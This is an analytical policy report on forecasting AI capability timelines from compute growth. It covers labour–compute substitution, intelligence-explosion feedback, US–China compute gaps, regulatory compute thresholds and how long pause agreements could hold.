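The faster pace changes which thresholds a slowdown could delay. A working month is about ten times as long as the 16 hours reported in May 2026. If horizons double every four months, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives around mid-2027, before the slowdown in the paper's projection begins. The paper's main example of a delayed milestone may then not be delayed. Horizons of a year or more, or of a month at high reliability, could still be delayed. The horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from tests on more than a hundred software tasks,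 so they cover only software work.

### A slowdown spreads out the odds

Forecasters don't know the compute requirement, so a slowdown changes the probability of crossing the threshold in each year. In a made-up example, the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next eight orders of magnitude of effective compute, so each order of magnitude has a 12.5% chance of containing it. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year (10x), the chance of crossing the threshold is 12.5% in each year. If it grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5x), the chance is 5%.

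| By the end of year | Steady growth of 1 order a year | Steady growth of 0.4 | Growth of 1 for three years, then 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 40% | 62.5% |

In the last column, the median moves only 18 months, from year 4 to year 5.5. The date by which the forecaster is 80% confident the threshold will be reached moves from year 6.4 to year 11.5. A slowdown that begins in a few years therefore delays the late tail much more than the median. This is one reason Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder stretched to 2085 while his median was 2032.

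The years before the slowdown also become especially important, because in the example the yearly chance of crossing the threshold falls by more than half after year 3. If the threshold hasn't been crossed by then, the expected wait is longer than the old trend suggests, even though part of the range has been ruled out. The remaining five orders of magnitude would take 12.5 years to cover at 0.4 a year.

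A real forecast would give more probability to the more plausible requirements instead of spreading it evenly. If most of the probability lay well beyond the point where compute slows, the slowdown would delay the median by much more than 18 months.

### Can researchers replace computation?

All of this assumes that less compute means less progress. AI systems that do research could make that assumption false, because a developer could run many copies of them on the hardware it already has. Whether this works depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more compute, just as extra drivers are useless without more trucks. At any value below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed supply of compute caps the pace of research however much labour there is. If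 σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how much compute developers bought per researcher. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so developers should have bought much more of it per researcher if σ is high, but barely more if σ is low. The paper's data covered 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, at various times between 2014 and 2024.

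With compute measured in FLOP, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. With compute measured by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the scale of the largest training run, the estimate was −0.10. This second measure assumes that researchers have to test ideas close to the scale at which they will use them. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and compute can't replace each other at all.

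The estimates conflict because they use different units of compute. Developers spent a growing share of their money on compute while the price of a FLOP fell and the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If compute is measured in FLOPs, developers spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper, which suggests they were replacing other inputs with it. If it is measured in frontier-sized experiments, the share rose even though compute got more expensive, so developers apparently can't do without it.

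The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments by assumption, which badly undermines the second estimate. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The first estimate has better data, but allowing for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the first estimate were correct.

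### When feedback becomes explosive

A low σ would make a software feedback loop very hard to sustain on fixed hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where φ describes how existing progress affects the search for more. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms then allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and they in turn find better algorithms. If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be greater than 1. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers would already produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

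The middle case, with σ equal to 1, doesn't guarantee an explosion either. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate the returns to software research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Feedback can build on itself only if this number is above 1. Central estimates based on counts of published papers were above 1, but with very wide uncertainty. The estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff figures is about 0.95. But compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so if AI adds only labour, the returns fall to a third of that estimate, or roughly 0.3.

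These figures could be too low, because developers also use ideas from academia, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover, though only a large developer could run such experiments at the frontier.

### Davidson's case for progress on fixed hardware

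Tom Davidson argues that compute probably wouldn't stop such a loop early on. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he converts each value of σ into a speed limit, which is how much faster algorithms could improve if the supply of brilliant AI researchers were unlimited and compute stayed fixed. With labour and compute weighted equally, the limit is

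2^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 (an estimate for US manufacturing) | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson finds it implausible that compute would limit the speedup in AI progress to less than 10x. An unlimited number of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, run them at a smaller scale and make all the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few similar ways to get more from its equipment, so he thinks estimates from manufacturing overstate the compute bottleneck. The ratio of labour to capital also varied only about twofold in those studies, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. And the studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. When other forecasters surveyed eight AI researchers,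 the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

Davidson also argues that researchers can run more experiments even if compute stays fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier count, and that these still take as large a share of the available compute. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments has fallen for a decade without slowing algorithmic progress.

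That answers the strictest version of the objection well, but developers' total research compute grew enormously over the same decade. The record therefore shows that progress can continue with fewer frontier-sized experiments, but not that it can continue when compute of every kind stops growing.

The speed limits also depend on the weight given to compute. With a weight of two-thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of spending, the limit at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32x to about 8x. A critic in the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* questioned whether a limit should be calculated from today's mix of labour and compute at all. The critic argued that if the world had the same chips but only one slow researcher, the formula would give the same maximum speed-up from a far slower starting pace. In reply, Davidson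 accepted much of a related objection, that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. He thought this supported a σ closer to 1, but was less persuasive if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments.

He tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute will rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set a lower bar, measured in years of progress at recent rates. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten.

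### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) judge that AI progress would not keep accelerating if human staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They multiply three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI's capabilities, and how much better capabilities add to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

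The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Each additional point takes about 15% more effective compute. The paper assumes that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, so the feedback loop between capability and research sustains itself only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

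Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56. The true figure should be lower than 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and because faster engineering raises total research effort by less than it raises the engineers' own output.

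Two things could reverse the result. First, the 9% is an average, and the effect of each point seems to be rising. If, hypothetically, AI had raised productivity 1.5x over the first ten points and then from 1.5x to 4x over the last six, each of those six would have added about 18%, above the 15% threshold. Second, that threshold is based on algorithms improving 3x a year. If they improve 10x a year, which is Ho's estimate with post-training included, and research effort still grows 3x, the threshold falls to about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

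Two months later, in November, METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, which makes a weak loop less likely. But fast progress alone isn't enough to determine how strong the feedback is. Burtsev (2026) shows in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that more compute or staff can speed up development without making it self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying process may at first look like ordinary growth. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout, so its record can't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

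Some of the direct evidence suggests that AI agents doing research still run out of ideas quickly. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Their first improvements were cheap, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1%. The data on the agents' gains come from a single run, and newer models may do better.

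Even an endless supply of ideas might not be enough if the best algorithms work only at large scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available. They also offer the counterargument that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, developers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

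### If compute growth halves

The table compares the predictions if compute growth falls from 4x a year to 2x, for a threshold that was three years away. It assumes that algorithms were improving 3.7x a year before the slowdown.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | New wait |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 1.9x a year | 6 years |
| Compute and a human staff that keeps growing | Slightly above 1.9x | About 5.5 years |
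| Research labour alone, without runaway feedback | 3.7x a year | About 4 years |
| AI labour in a self-sustaining loop | Accelerates | Possibly under 3 years |

The first two rows follow from the theory of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The last is Davidson's scenario, which applies in full only if AI can already do most of the research when compute growth slows. If automated research is two years away, halving compute growth pushes it back to between 2.7 and 4 years away, depending on which of the other rows is right. Automated research could then make the remaining progress within months. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model fall between the extremes, because in both, AI labour speeds up research but compute still limits it.

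For the next few years, a wait of four to five and a half years seems the most reasonable range. Progress since 2024 has outpaced compute by too much for the first row to explain it fully, and the measured feedback is too weak to rely on the last row. Outsiders could eventually test the rows' different predictions. If growth in developers' compute slowed but the training compute needed for a given ability kept falling at the old rate, that would indicate that labour was replacing compute. If that rate fell too, the result would support the proportional model, which has not yet had a real test.

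## What can these dates tell governments about strategic disruption?

Strategic disruption is a rapid AI-driven shift in military, economic or political power. A government needs to know when someone could train a model, but also which ability would shift the balance of power, how many copies of the model that would take, and how soon its rivals could do the same.

### Cyber operations, the economy and weapons

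AI could disrupt cyber operations fairly early, because finding and exploiting software flaws resembles the tasks used to measure METR's time horizons. Using the earlier conversion from effective compute to time horizons, training a model that completes month-long software tasks half the time takes about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker, who can often try again after a failed break-in. An employer needs a much higher success rate, and reaching 99% takes about 100 times more compute.

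Automating the economy takes even more compute. In the same terms, point estimates for automating all cognitive work run from 2 × 10^32 to 10^35 FLOP, which is two to almost five orders of magnitude above the cyber case. If effective compute grows 10x a year, AI could change cyber operations two to five years before it could do all cognitive work. At 4x a year, the difference is three to eight years.

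Weapons development is harder to put a date on. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) wrote that the largest language models already had scientific knowledge that could help with chemical or biological attacks. But a working weapon also takes materials, equipment and testing, which training compute can't replace. The main compute-based forecasts also don't estimate how much compute weapons development would require.

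Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix flaws first, so even confirming that a model has an ability doesn't show who gains from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders, or weakens existing safeguards in biology.

### From one model to millions of copies

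A government can estimate the delay between training and economic disruption from the compute needed to run the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token and produces 100 tokens a second. One copy then needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which one H100 can supply at a tenth of its rated 8-bit speed. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s for inference at the end of 2025, enough to run 850,000 copies. If each copy worked around the clock at a person's pace, they would do the work of about 3.6 million full-time employees, or 2% of the US workforce.

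A few thousand copies of an advanced AI might be enough for a campaign of cyberattacks, so that kind of disruption could come within weeks of training. Running enough copies to match the whole US workforce would take almost 50 times OpenAI's inference capacity. If OpenAI's capacity grew 4.6x a year, the recent growth rate of agentic inference worldwide, it would reach that level in two and a half years.

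Organisations also have to change how they work to use advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats deployment as a separate stage from technical ability. Nobody knows how long deployment would take, but some delay is almost certain.

A country can gain a lot by widely adopting a slightly older model. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that China focuses more on efficiency, adoption and uses in the physical world, partly because it lacks compute and capital. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that Chinese developers are increasingly winning customers worldwide on price, although the best American systems remain more capable.

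### How soon can others follow?

Suppose the leader crosses a threshold today, and another developer has a hundredth of its compute. If the follower's budget stays flat, better algorithms and cheaper chips have to make up the factor of 100. With algorithms improving 3x to 6x a year and price-performance improving 1.4x, the wait is between

log(100) / log(3 × 1.4) ≈ 3.2 years

and

log(100) / log(6 × 1.4) ≈ 2.2 years

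The wait changes if the follower can't buy better chips or can keep raising its budget. The last row uses Scher's estimate of how fast developers catch up with existing abilities.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Better chips, flat budget | No better chips, flat budget | Better chips, budget growing 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.2 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 6x | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
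| 20x | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The follower reaches only the level the leader had at the start. For a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, reaching that level may be all that matters. In a contest between armed forces, the leader's further progress also matters.

Measured lags are mostly shorter than these. Scharre counts 35 months between the release of AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures) and an open-source equivalent, 14 months for GPT-3 and seven for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on its capability index by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download them), so this is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag.

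The gap looks smaller by another common measure, the difference in test scores. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models. But a gap in scores doesn't translate into months, and it shrinks automatically as models approach a test's maximum score.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

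China's lag is shorter than in the worked example partly because its compute gap is much smaller than a hundredfold. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* estimates that American companies control 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies 10%. An investment firm is a weak source, but other figures are similar. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites an estimate that big American technology companies will spend $791 billion on capital investment in 2026, 6.7 times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

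Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That puts the total at about 2 million, or a tenth of the world's stock. With a sevenfold gap and a budget growing 2.5x a year, the follower calculation gives a lag of eight to ten months, close to the measured lag of seven months. The agreement may be partly luck, because national totals don't show how much compute each developer has.

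The gap would be far wider if China had to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73x in 2026 to 11x in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3x to 9x. Multiplying these puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at about 1/200 of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1/100 in 2028. The hundredfold example would be about right for a country with only new Huawei chips, but China also has smuggled chips, older imports and other chipmakers.

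Individual data centres show a similar difference in scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The Huawei site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then, Meta's Hyperion is due to have 26 times as many.

Export policy could change these numbers quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so the shipment would more than double China's stock of computing power. Chinese developers would also welcome Nvidia's software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes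 the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to continue to prefer Western hardware for training.

Distillation can shorten the lag without any new chips, because the follower benefits from compute the leader paid for. Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) removes the need for a training run. Publishing the weights has the same effect, and others can soon remove the model's safeguards. Scharre reports that making an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 took only 19 hours of training.

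Neither method supplies the compute to run the model. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run a tenth as many copies, which is enough for cyberattacks but far from enough to match the leader's economic output. Protecting weights is therefore most useful for delaying disruption that needs few copies.

### Scharre's projections

Scharre wrote for American policymakers who wanted rules that would not soon become outdated. He started from GPT-4, which took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million to train in 2022, and projected the growth of the largest training run in two ways. One continues the trends of the time, with training compute doubling every seven months. The other adds limits by lengthening the doubling time for cost by 1.5 months each year and assuming that chips stop improving by 2035.

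| Year | Cost on trend | FLOP on trend | Cost with limits | FLOP with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8 × 10^27 | $1.2 billion | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10^29 | $4.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| 2033 | $600 billion | 10^31 | $12 billion | 8.1 × 10^28 |
| 2036 | $8 trillion | 3.5 × 10^32 | $30 billion | 2.1 × 10^29 |

The limits delay a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by six years, but delay a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's by only about two years. Scharre concludes that governments should prepare for much more powerful systems whether or not growth slows.

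The projection with limits has been accurate so far. Interpolating between its figures gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, which is what Grok 4 used. Its later figures now look low. Scharre assumed that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, but four cloud companies plan capital projects worth over $700 billion in 2026 alone. The projection also assumes that cost growth slows at a rate he calls arbitrary.

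He also estimated what export controls could achieve. An actor limited to chips from 2020 would pay about ten times as much for a frontier run by 2027. Algorithmic progress at his rate of 2.7x a year would make up that factor in 2.3 years, which fits his conclusion that such actors would be two to three years behind. One of his examples overstates how fast they would catch up. In it, algorithms alone cut a restricted actor's cost for a 2028 frontier model from $120 billion to $600 million in four years, but at his own rate the cost would fall only to $2.3 billion. The lower figure seems to include savings from better chips, which the actor is supposed to lack.

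### Legal thresholds

Some rules apply to models based on their training compute. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, on the grounds that they may pose systemic risks. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Scharre explains that the Biden administration chose 10^26 because it was above any publicly known model, without evidence that models became dangerous at that point. A compute threshold is useful mainly because a developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance, while nobody can reliably predict the model's capabilities.

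A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute used for AI and assumed developers would divide it among models of different sizes as they had in the past. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. In April 2025, when they wrote, there were about 30 models above the lower threshold and two above the higher one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with 2030 scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. The two forecasts are compatible, but they rely on the same database, so they don't confirm each other.

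The number of regulated models could be higher or lower. Kumar and Manning note that European and American rules would not cover a model available only in China, but might cover companies that modify someone else's model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 builds on V3, but a regulator might count them separately.

Regulators could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that rule to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the workload manageable, but as the largest run grew, older models would no longer be covered, even if they were still dangerous.

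Governments that want to control a particular ability have to lower the compute threshold over time. With algorithms improving 3x to 6x a year, a developer can match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after about one to two years. Scharre sees a case for leaving the threshold at 10^26, because it would eventually cover copies of much more powerful models that take less compute to train than the originals.

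A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues against basing rules on models at all, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. GPT-5 supports this objection, since it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and a threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its successor. Governments can still use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

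### Why agreements to pause may not last

Governments could also use compute to verify an agreement to restrain AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute and that few companies have much of it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could harmonise and monitor national rules based on compute.

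*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that growing compute limits how long a pause can last. In its main example, two countries stop improving their AI while one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarted at once, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it relies heavily on the leader's ideas and has fewer left to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so the follower would catch up in 8.6 months if it restarted after one year and in 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

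The other country has less and less time to notice and respond, so monitoring has to become more intensive. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they catch it within w months is

1 − e^(−m × w)

Deterring the follower takes a rate of at least 0.383 / w in Gan's example, where 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.0556, because beyond that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. These two limits meet when

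w = 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9, and after that the countries can no longer sustain the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Agreements between more equal rivals end sooner. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would have the United States and China pause for five years, much longer than any of these limits.

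Gan's exact dates mean little, because he had no evidence for the values that each country places on winning or surviving. Monitoring that is just sufficient to deter cheating would also catch it only 32% of the time. His more general point, that extra chips make a secret restart faster, is convincing, and it makes forecasts of compute growth relevant to treaties. In Gan's formula for two equal rivals, cheating becomes worthwhile once it produces a 12-month lead. Their agreement lasts 12.4 months if compute grows 4x a year, and about 22 months if it grows 2x a year. A treaty that limited chips as well as training would directly delay the point at which cheating becomes worthwhile.

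### Planning for early dates

Planning for the early end of a forecast range makes sense mainly because preparation takes time. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and a threshold has a 20% chance of arriving within three years. A government that waits for better evidence accepts a 20% chance of facing the threshold without the safeguard. Building it now is worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of the damage it would prevent in that case, even without counting its later value. Scharre argues that waiting for visible harm will almost certainly mean regulating too late, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends treating advanced AI the same way.

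Treating the forecast as a deadline is risky because the date may move by years in either direction, as Lifland's did. A programme built around one year could leave a country unprepared if advanced AI came sooner, and could lose its funding if the year passed without it. Publishing a deadline might also encourage rivals to race towards it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends agreeing in advance on events that would make a government revise its plans. Two of its examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Two working weeks are about five times the 16-hour horizon that METR reported in May 2026. Models will reach two weeks at 50% success in early 2027 if horizons double every four months, or in September 2027 if they double every seven. Success on METR's tests would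 not prove that AI could run a real project, but a government that uses the software trigger should decide now how it will respond.

Some policies depend much less than others on knowing when advanced AI will arrive. Governments can adjust help for displaced workers as they see job losses, but they have to protect model weights before anyone steals them. They also get some warning of larger training runs, because they can watch the data centres being built.
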